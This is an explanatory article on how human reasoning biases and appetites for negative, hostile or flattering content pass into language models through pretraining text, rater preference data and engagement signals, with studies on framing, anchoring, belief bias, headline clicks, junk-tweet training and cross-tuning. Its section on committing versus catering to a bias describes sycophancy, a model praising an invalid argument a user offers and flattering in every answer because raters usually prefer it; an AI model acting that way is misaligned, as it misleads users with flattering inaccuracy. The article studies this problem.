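# How human cognitive biases and preferences for harmful content pass into trained models

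## Human biases and the training signals that carry them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote and from people's judgments of the models' answers. Recommender systems, the programs that choose and order the posts in a social media feed, learn from clicks, replies and viewing time. These records of human behaviour contain much of what people know and value, but also their reasoning errors and their attraction to frightening, hostile or flattering content. A training procedure that rewards matching the records has no built-in way to exclude either.

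Reasoning errors are easy to confuse with attractions, but only an error, by definition, departs from a right answer. The evidence for the two is also quite different.

### Cognitive biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard of logic, probability or consistent choice. When a model learns from millions of people, their random mistakes tend to cancel out, but systematic ones remain because they lean the same way.

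Framing is a bias when judged by the standard of consistent choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths: either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although the programmes were the same. Neither choice is wrong by itself, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two groups are compared.

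Anchoring is a bias in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it. In the best-known demonstration, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the wheel stop at 65 typically guessed 45%, while those who saw it stop at 10 typically guessed 25%.

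Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument as logically valid because its conclusion is believable. For example, the syllogism "All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; therefore all roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but it is invalid because the premises allow roses to be some other thing with petals. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reports a classic experiment by Evans and colleagues in which people accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. Trippas and colleagues then pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and concluded that believability mostly shifts how ready people are to call any argument valid. It does not in general damage their ability to tell valid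 arguments from invalid ones, though this varies with a person's reasoning ability.

Many of psychology's famous results have been hard to replicate, but framing and anchoring were both among the ten effects that replicated consistently when Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, re-ran 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. But the political scientist Brian Gaines did not get the original framing result when he tried the disease problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the story was uncomfortably realistic. Other teams working at the same time did.

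*Judgment under Uncertainty* describes the mental shortcuts behind such errors as "highly economical and usually effective". Trippas and colleagues likewise note that relying on prior belief often helps people. It misleads them when the task is to judge the form of an argument.

### Content preferences

A content preference is a tendency to attend to, share or reward one kind of content, such as angry or flattering text, over another. Some of the best evidence on clicking comes from Upworthy, a news site known for click-bait. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They registered their hypotheses before they had access to the main data, and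 used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word takes the average click rate from 1.39% to roughly 1.42%. The story itself cannot explain the difference, because all the headlines in a test belonged to the same story. Other wording in the headlines might explain part of it, because the tests randomized which headline each visitor saw but not the words in it. The effect still held after the researchers adjusted for length and complexity.

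The finding that negative words raise clicks has since held up in two checks, but the finding that positive words lower them held up in only one. Matias (2024), one of the people who published the Upworthy archive, reported that 22% of its tests had probably not assigned visitors at random, most likely because a server cache showed everyone the same headline until the cache expired. Robertson and colleagues re-ran their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. A second team, which had also found that negative emotion words raise clicks after comparing 24,333 pairs of headlines from the archive, re-ran its analysis without those tests and saw no difference. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, had two language models rate the meaning of whole headlines instead of counting words. Negative headlines still drew more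 clicks, but positive headlines no longer drew fewer.

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) wrote the standard reference on sharing, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional ones. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets on gun control, 17% on same-sex marriage and 24% on climate change. Whether positive or negative words spread depended on the topic. Tweets about climate change were retweeted more when they contained negative words. On same-sex marriage, which people were mostly celebrating at the time, tweets with positive words were retweeted more and those with negative words less.

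This study had no random assignment, and criticism focused on that. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the link between moral-emotional words and sharing on the original tweets, then tested for it in six other collections. Without controls for variables such as follower count, the effect appeared in only two of the six, and it disappeared in one of those two when they added the controls. They also tested a deliberately absurd alternative predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z occur in a tweet. This count predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and on its own it did better than moral-emotional words in five.

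Members of the original team responded with more data. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, ran a pre-registered replication on 849,266 messages and found 15% more sharing per word. Their meta-analysis of 27 studies from five laboratories found 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 19%. So the association holds on average but is smaller than the widely cited 20%. More messages of the same kind cannot show whether the words themselves caused the sharing or something correlated with them did. The association also varies by type of word and topic. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that among tweets about COVID-19 research papers, each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, but found no association for negative words.

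Clicks and shares do not follow the same pattern. Sad words raised clicks on Upworthy but were associated with fewer retweets on all three of Brady's topics. Moral words and words of fear lowered clicks, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Robertson and colleagues suggest that clicking is private, while sharing is public and shaped by reputation and group loyalty. The comparison is rough because the platforms, subjects and dictionaries also differed. It still rules out a general human appetite for negativity that would show up in any record of behaviour, so what a system learns depends on which action its designers chose to record.

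### Three training signals

Pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, uses human text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training then adjusts the model to make the token the human author wrote more probable. What people write is often true, but training rewards the model for predicting it even when it is false. If most authors who discussed the roses argument called it valid, a model that predicted "valid" would score better than one that reasoned correctly and predicted "invalid".

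Fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Much of fine-tuning relies on raters, people paid to compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Their choices are called preference data. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how developers use this data to train a reward model, which learns to score any piece of text, and then train the language model to produce text that scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

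Developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to compose a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. But a comparison carries little information. Raters may mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a scale of five or eight points, and developers commonly reduce this to which answer won. If both answers are wrong, the comparison records only which wrong answer the rater liked better. RLHF also assumes that a higher score means better behaviour, one of several assumptions that Lambert and colleagues list. When raters share a bias, that assumption fails in a predictable direction.

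Recommender systems use engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The system predicts how a user will react to each post, and engagement-based ranking puts the posts with the strongest predicted reactions at the top, usually with a formula that weights each kind of reaction. Language models and image generators now get similar signals. Chatbots offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked them to pick one, and the image generator Midjourney learns from which of several pictures a user selects.

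Engagement is an imperfect measure of what people like. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, proposes a model in which moral-emotional posts spread because users want to signal group identity, because such posts attract attention, and because like buttons and ranking algorithms strengthen both tendencies. Under this model, recorded retweets depend partly on the system that displayed the tweets.

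### What people do and what they say they want

Economists call what a person's behaviour suggests they want a revealed preference, and what the person says they want when asked a stated preference. Someone might tell a survey that they want fewer furious political posts, then open the most furious one in their feed every evening. A system trained on clicks would learn only from what they opened. Upworthy's readers may have shown a similar gap. The site presented itself as a positive news outlet, and people who had perhaps chosen it for that reason still clicked more on the negative headlines. Nobody asked these readers what they wanted, so the gap is a guess. Lambert and colleagues note that researchers on recommender systems have long debated which of the two preferences a system should serve. It is not obvious that a system should always favour the stated one, because people also say what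 sounds respectable.

A rater's verdict falls somewhere between the two. The rater answers a question, as in a survey, but is comparing two particular texts and may choose the one they immediately like more.

A preference for emotional content is not in itself a reasoning error, and it can be useful. Bad news often concerns dangers that people would do well to know about, and Burton and colleagues grant that moral language can give people a shared identity and guide ethical behaviour. Calling the preference harmful requires evidence about its consequences. The content may leave readers with false beliefs, in a worse mood, or regretting the hour they spent on it. It may also harm someone else, such as the target of a hostile post. Click data do not show whether any of this happened, and Robertson and colleagues state that a click on a negative headline does not show how the reader felt. Blaming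 a trained system for the harm also requires knowing what the same people would have read or heard without it.

### Committing a bias and catering to it

A model makes a human error when its answers depart from the standard in the same way people's answers do. One example is calling the roses argument valid. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that models are more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable.

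A model caters to an error when it produces output that appeals to people who make that error. For example, a model might correctly mark the roses argument as invalid in a logic test, then praise the same argument when a user proudly offers it. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when accuracy or sound advice calls for something else. A model could also choose consistently in both versions of the disease problem, but write a leaflet about "200 lives saved" because that wording persuades people. A recommender system that ranks purely by engagement can only cater to errors, since it doesn't assess whether posts are true.

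Committing a bias and catering to a user's bias need different tests and remedies. To test for belief bias, a researcher gives the model arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions, without hinting at what anyone hopes to hear. To test for catering, the researcher keeps the argument the same and changes what the user seems to believe. Better reasoning should reduce the model's own errors, but it doesn't protect against a reward for pleasing people who are mistaken.

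A reward model that gives high scores to invalid arguments with believable conclusions may still be doing its task perfectly, which is to predict how human raters would score them. The language model trained on its scores then learns the raters' mistake.

### Reproducing a bias and amplifying it

A trained system amplifies a trait when it shows the trait more strongly than the human data it learned from, or than a neutral baseline. If people accept 92% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, as in the experiment by Evans and colleagues, a model that also accepts 92% reproduces the bias. A model that accepts 99% amplifies the bias, and one that accepts 60% is still biased, but less than people are.

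A model can turn raters' mild preference into a strong tendency if it always gives the answer they are most likely to prefer. If raters prefer the more flattering of two answers 60% of the time, a model would match them by flattering in 60% of its answers. If it instead flatters every time because flattery is usually preferred, it greatly exaggerates the raters' preference, even though no one asked for that.

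The average headline in the Upworthy tests drew about 52 clicks, and one more negative word added about one click. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about seven, so an editor looking at a single test could not have seen the effect. A system that learns from all the tests together can detect it and apply it to every headline it ranks.

The two baselines in the definition of amplification can give opposite results. A feed might show a larger share of angry posts than a chronological feed from the same accounts, but a smaller share than users' clicks suggest they want. It would then amplify anger relative to the chronological feed and reduce it relative to the clicks.

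## How human text passes on emotional, false and aggressive content

During pretraining, a model learns to predict what people wrote, whether or not it is true, so it predicts common errors and insults about as often as they occur in its training text.

### Why the best predictor repeats the myth

The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the corpus, the text it learns from.

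Suppose the corpus has many passages about cracking your knuckles. In 30% of them the author goes on to say that it causes arthritis, which is a myth, and in the other 70% that it is harmless. If the model gives the myth a probability of q, its average loss at this point is

−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

A model that had worked out that the myth is false, and gave it a probability of only 1%, would have an average loss of 1.39. At 10% the loss falls to 0.76 and at 30% to 0.61, but at 50% it rises to 0.69. The minimum is at exactly 30%, where the slope of the formula, −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q), is zero. For any other split, too, the loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its share of the text. Knowing the truth about knuckles therefore lowers the loss only as far as it helps the model predict what people write about them.

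A real model also uses the preceding words. The myth might come next in 2% of medical textbooks and 60% of forum posts, and a good predictor learns both rates. Likewise, one insult makes another more likely, so a model can be civil in most conversations and still have learned how hostile ones continue. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further training made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that they could still produce it when prompted.

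The answers users see also depend on how the program picks from the probabilities. If it draws at random in proportion to them, a myth that 30% of authors repeat appears in 30% of answers, so the model reproduces the corpus. If it always picks the most probable continuation, that myth never appears, but a myth that 60% of authors repeat appears every time, which amplifies it without any further training.

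*TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of test questions about common misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that the training text makes likely. It warned that larger models might give more of them because they predict the text better. GPT-4 still got fewer than 60% of the multiple-choice questions right, according to the survey *AI Deception* (2023). GPT-4 is now out of date, but pretraining still rewards prediction in the same way.

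Most developers keep their training text secret, so researchers can rarely check a model's beliefs against it. OLMo's training text is public, and *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to measure how much exposure models had to different names, then asked models which of two names was more popular. The answers followed exposure in the training text more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia, especially in the larger models. Popularity is a harmless example, but the models' judgments of it largely reflected what people wrote about. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* suggests that models may also copy some faulty inferences from human text.

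### A corpus that people have already sorted

The 30% in the knuckle example is a share of the texts that somebody bothered to write and somebody else kept. A person whose knuckles never hurt has little reason to post about it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, make the more general point that people remember and pass on some kinds of content more readily than others, so the text that reaches a corpus has long been selected for what people find interesting.

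Votes can add another round of selection. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only those whose link had at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). The votes were a readily available sign that other people had found a page worthwhile, but a page can also earn upvotes by being funny or infuriating.

Data from Twitter suggest that selecting posts by popularity favors a more negative tone. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses a million public posts from the platform. About 43% had no likes, retweets, replies or quotes, and fewer than 3% had more than 500. The researchers used automatic classifiers to score short popular posts and long ignored posts on a scale from 0 to 1. The short popular posts averaged 0.175 for negative sentiment and 0.016 for anger, compared with 0.058 and 0.003 for the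 long ignored posts. Because the two groups also differ in length, popularity may not explain all of the gap.

Filtering text for quality can make it less toxic without making it less negative. Xing and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort tweets into junk and high quality. Its instructions counted conspiracy theories, clickbait and posts that flaunt exotic holidays as junk, and "thoughtful analysis or insight" as high quality. Three human annotators agreed with 76% of its labels. On average, the junk was more toxic, but the high-quality tweets were more negative (0.254 against 0.199) because they included a lot of long political commentary.

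### What survives when a model retells a story

Psychologists study this kind of selection with a laboratory version of the telephone game. One person reads a story and retells it, the next retells that version, and the researchers record which details survive. After registering their hypotheses, Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran the game with ChatGPT in early 2023, using material from five earlier experiments with people. For each experiment, they ran five separate chains of three steps, in which ChatGPT shortened a text and then repeatedly shortened its own summary.

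ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people. In a story about a woman flying to Australia, it kept a larger share of the bad events, such as sitting next to a man with a nasty cold, than of the good ones, such as a move to business class. The difference was about 12 percentage points. It mostly turned ambiguous details, such as a man "taking" an old woman's bag, into something bad. Social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, had an advantage of about 32 points over facts such as the weather. The largest difference, about 52 points, came from a report on running shoes in which ChatGPT kept the warning about sprained ankles and dropped most of the rest. Details that fitted gender stereotypes had an advantage of only 6 points.

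Most of the loss happened in the first summary, so a single request was enough to produce the effect. Some details differed from the human results. People had retained gossip and ordinary social information equally well, but ChatGPT retained more of the gossip.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that the training text must be full of such content. That is a reasonable guess, but they could not inspect the text. ChatGPT had also been fine-tuned on human ratings, and the experiment cannot separate the two influences. The researchers tested only one version of one model, with one wording of the request. ChatGPT may also have kept the warning about ankles simply because it is good advice for a friend who wants to buy the shoes.

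A later retelling experiment found no general slide towards sadness. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) took 116 short stories, each written to be happy, mildly happy, mildly sad or sad, and gave ChatGPT the same instructions that human retellers had received. Readers rated the emotions in every version, and the ratings stayed very stable over three retellings for both people and ChatGPT. This doesn't quite contradict Acerbi and Stubbersfield's earlier result, because their traveller had good and bad luck in the same story, so the two competed for space, while Breithaupt and colleagues' stories mostly had a single mood.

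Other experiments have found habits in models that people do not share. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) reports that models tend to lengthen a story as they pass it along, whereas people shorten it. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites work that found a strong bias towards factual information in models.

The clearest contrast comes from a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, which toned down highly emotional posts when passing them on. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote five versions of a social media post about changing jobs, from flat to hysterical, and had the model pass on the "important parts" through chains of 100 steps. Another model rated the emotional intensity from 1 to 7. The most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65, the next from 5.05 to 1.50, and the middle one by less than a point. A model imitating human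 retelling would be unlikely to do this, since strong emotion usually helps a story spread among people. Fine-tuning towards a measured, professional tone is a likely cause, though the experiment did not test for it.

Gemini still showed at least one human preference, however. When a text contained four competing political arguments, Gemini kept an average of 25% of the content of the two that people tend to find persuasive and 14% of the content of the weaker two. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not use the five texts from 2023, so their result does not show whether a current model asked to shorten the Australia story would still keep the nasty cold and leave out business class.

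### Training on popular tweets

All the retelling experiments used finished models and inferred something about their training. Xing and colleagues instead changed the training text. They asked whether training a model on a lot of social media junk makes it worse, and borrowed the term "brain rot", which describes the supposed effect of such content on people.

They defined junk in two ways, by engagement and by quality. Under the engagement definition, junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. For the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini classified the tweets using the instructions described above. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, which is tiny for pretraining. The researchers took four small open models already trained as assistants, continued their next-token training on one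 of the sets, and then briefly fine-tuned them again on 5,000 example requests and answers. They also trained on mixtures with 20%, 50% and 80% junk.

Junk by the engagement definition did more damage than junk by the quality definition. Meta's Llama 3 8B was affected most. When told to reason step by step on a set of hard school science questions, it scored 57.2% after junk and 72.1% after the control tweets, and its score fell steadily as the share of junk rose. On a test of finding and combining details in long texts, it scored 71.0 after junk and 89.7 after the control. The other three models lost between about 4 and 7 points on the science questions. Junk by the quality definition lowered Llama's science score by about 9 points, but mixing in just 20% good tweets removed the loss.

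The most common failure was an answer with no reasoning at all. This accounted for about three quarters of Llama's wrong answers after engagement junk, perhaps because the model had just been trained on short tweets. But length doesn't explain the whole decline. In a separate comparison, training on tweets selected by length alone lowered the score on the science questions by 10 points, while selecting by popularity alone lowered it by 17.

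Xing and colleagues tested personality with multiple-choice questions about what the model would do in a given situation. After training on engagement junk, Llama scored 75.7 out of 100 for psychopathy, against 39.7 after the control tweets, and 47.0 for narcissism, against 21.9. These are the study's least reliable numbers. Llama scored 2.2 for psychopathy before any extra training, so even the control tweets, which nobody had liked or shared, raised the score by 37.5 points. With half junk and half control, the score was 29.4, lower than with no junk. Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, went from 0.3 to 1.1. Xing and colleagues note that the junk was angrier and more self-centred than the control text, which they call a potential explanation.

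The control set is extreme because it sits at the opposite end of both scales from the junk. Two further comparisons with Llama are more informative. One used random tweets, and the other C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Extra training text | Science questions | Long-text test | Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
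| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Cleaned web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Long tweets with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web pages lowered scores on the science questions about half as much as training on junk did, so much of that loss comes from further training a finished model on raw text of any kind. On the long-text test, web pages did little harm, but random tweets did most of the damage that popular tweets did. Popular tweets were the most harmful training data on every measure, but much of the effect comes from tweets in general or from the training procedure.

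The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the gap between junk and control on the long-text test shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. The experiment provides little evidence about models trained on trillions of tokens of which tweets are a small part. Xing and colleagues state that they were not trying to simulate this kind of training. They are concerned with models that developers keep updating on fresh text from the web.

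Fine-tuning on nearly five times as many tokens as the junk only partly repaired the damage, leaving Llama 17 points below its original score on the science questions. Further training on clean web pages helped less. Some of the 17-point loss is probably not due to the junk, since training on the control tweets alone had lowered the score by 5 points. When GPT-4o-mini criticised Llama's answers and had it try again, up to six times, Llama skipped its reasoning about as rarely as before it was trained on the junk. When Llama criticised its own answers instead, it made even more errors.

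### Toxic text that makes correction easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a case in which it was worth keeping some bad text in the training data rather than removing it all. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data. Then they measured how toxic the models' output was on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after applying several standard corrections.

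Without correction, the models imitated their training text, as expected. On one set of prompts, the model trained only on clean text scored 41.4 for toxicity, and the model trained on 10% 4chan text scored 49.5. After correction, the 4chan model was the less toxic of the two. Steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept while it writes, worked best. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score to 36.3 and the 4chan model's to 16.3. Training on preference data lowered them to 38.9 and 27.5. After fine-tuning on good examples, the two models scored nearly the same (39.3 and 37.6). With steering, the benefit of including 4chan text was greatest at about 10% and shrank beyond that.

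Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts overlap, and they hypothesize that rare ones overlap most. If a model has seen little abuse, its representation of abuse would overlap with other concepts, and suppressing it would damage them too. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became more distinct as the researchers added examples of it. In the 1B model, training on 4chan also made toxic text somewhat easier for simple classifiers to detect from the model's internal activity.

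Strong steering brought the 4chan model's score down to 2.6, but it also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text, and by more than the same steering did to the clean model. Both models are very small by current standards. The result also assumes that somebody applies the steering, and without it the 4chan model is more abusive than the clean one.

### What filtering removes, and what it costs

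Most recent research on filtering instead targets dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning often only suppresses what a model has learned, and further fine-tuning can undo it, so developers would prefer the model never learn it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted relearning this material after 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of such text.

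Filters can also remove single tokens rather than whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this gives a better trade-off between removing unwanted capabilities and keeping the others, and that it becomes more effective as models grow. But the paper calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because the classifier removes whatever is related to a subject, including tokens that would not have helped anyone do harm. A large enough model might also learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses.

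It is less clear that the same approach would work on anger or popular myths. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a survey of research needs, is more hopeful that the choice of pretraining text can shape a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge. But it warns that experiments on this are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. A developer who filters badly may have to pretrain the model again.

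Filtering out toxic text can also make models less capable. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Longpre and others in which it made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. A model that cannot recognise abuse is poorly suited to moderation and may fail to detect abuse in its own output.

In practice, developers filter out content that is easier to detect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content, and leaves detectors for individual harms to future versions. An angry column or a confident claim about folk medicine could pass all of these filters.

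Myths are especially hard to filter because the people who debunk them use the same words. Suppose 30% of the passages about knuckle cracking say it causes arthritis, and the rest say it is harmless. If a filter deletes half of the passages that repeat the myth and no others, the myth's share falls to about 18%. If the filter detects the topic instead of the claim, it also deletes half of the passages that say cracking is harmless. The corpus then has half as many passages about knuckle cracking, but the best predictor still assigns the myth a probability of 30%.

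## Where language models' errors of judgement come from

A model can learn a myth from text that states it. But people rarely write that a random number swayed their estimate, so if a model learns this bias, called anchoring, from human text, it must learn it from slight shifts across many estimates. The bias could also come from fine-tuning or from chance events during training. Researchers have tried to separate these sources by comparing models that share one part of their training and differ in another.

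### Scoring a bias

A test for anchoring needs two versions of the same question, because a single answer can't show the bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives an example in which the model plays a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who must decide what share of the testing equipment to use for a new protocol. The control prompt contains only the question of what share the model chooses, from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt adds a question before that one, about whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%.

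The score compares the control answer a₁ with the treatment answer a₂:

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

The sign k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answer shifts the way people's answers do. The 74% anchor should pull answers up, so k is −1 here. A model that answers 50% without the anchor and 70% with it scores −(50 − 70)/70, or 0.29. If the anchor doesn't change the answer, the score is 0, and if the answer drops to 40%, the score is −0.2. Scores run from −1 to 1.

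The formula can give different scores to shifts of the same size. A move from 10% to 30% is also a shift of 20 points, but it scores 0.67. Some researchers divide by the length of the scale instead, which gives 0.2 in both cases, so scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

The prompts come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), which provides 1,000 pairs of prompts for each of 30 biases, with each set spread over 200 management scenarios. With that many pairs, Itzhak and colleagues treat an average score within 0.088 of zero as possible noise.

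A model can score zero for anchoring bias without having good judgement, for example because it answers 50% to every question or hasn't understood what it was asked.

### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with example answers. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models for three biases before and after instruction tuning.

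The decoy effect is a change of preference caused by adding an option that nobody should want. In one prompt, a phone with a quality rating of 40 costs $130 and another with a rating of 60 costs $350. Adding a third phone, also rated 60 but priced at $438, tends to push people towards the $350 one.

The certainty effect is an extra attraction to sure outcomes. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities multiplied by four, so by the usual standard of consistent choice a person should pick the same prize both times.

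For belief bias, the researchers compared arguments about real things, such as diamonds and gems, with arguments of the same form about made-up things called "zint" and "thade". In all these tests, the score was the share of treatment prompts in which a model chose the option that the bias favours, minus the same share for control prompts. A model that chose this option in 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts would score 0.20.

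| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, with RLHF as well | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

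Every score in the table rose after tuning, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI may have changed other things between its versions, so the T5 and Mistral comparisons isolate the effect of tuning better. The decoy effect was less consistent. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 when the decoy favoured the more expensive product, because it chose that product nearly every time even without a decoy and could hardly choose it more often.

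Part of the contrast between the tuned and pretrained models may come from how they were measured. The tuned models wrote out their choices, but the pretrained ones often replied with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities the pretrained models gave to each possible answer. In the decoy test, pretrained GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was, so its choices couldn't show a human bias about the products.

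One result suggests that a bias can be present but hidden before tuning. The researchers put a few unrelated examples before the question, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, to show the models what kind of answer to give. Pretrained Mistral's certainty score then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about what the tuned version had scored without examples. The other pretrained models still scored low. *Instructed to Bias* left open whether the biases came from pretraining, fine-tuning or both.

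### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In the 2025 experiment, Itzhak and colleagues investigated that question with a method called cross-tuning. They used two pretrained models with public training data, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant. Google had fine-tuned T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each dataset. If the biases came from the instruction data, both models should show similar biases after training on the same dataset.

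They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. They tested the resulting 12 models on Malberg and colleagues' 30 biases, plus the certainty effect and belief bias.

The direction of belief bias on valid arguments depended on the pretrained model, and the dataset used for further training made almost no difference. OLMo averaged −0.20 after training on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 and 0.10.

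To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and used the silhouette score to measure how well the models separated into groups. For each model, a is its average distance to the other models in its group, and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The silhouette score is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b) over all the models. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and separate, and close to 0 when they overlap.

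Grouping by pretrained model gave a score of 0.104, and grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, barely above the 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that chose its own two groups also reached 0.104. In a finer analysis of separate scenarios, its groups matched the pretrained models almost perfectly. That analysis did find a reliable effect of the instruction data, but it was about half as strong as the effect of the pretrained model (0.034 against 0.066).

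The researchers then checked six versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other groups had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. Grouping the models by pretrained model again scored higher than grouping them by fine-tuning data (0.096 against 0.014).

So pretraining mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models with the same pretraining were on average only about 11% closer to each other than to the other models, and chance differences in training could reverse a bias. The three T5 models trained on Flan, for example, scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 for the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one already owns.

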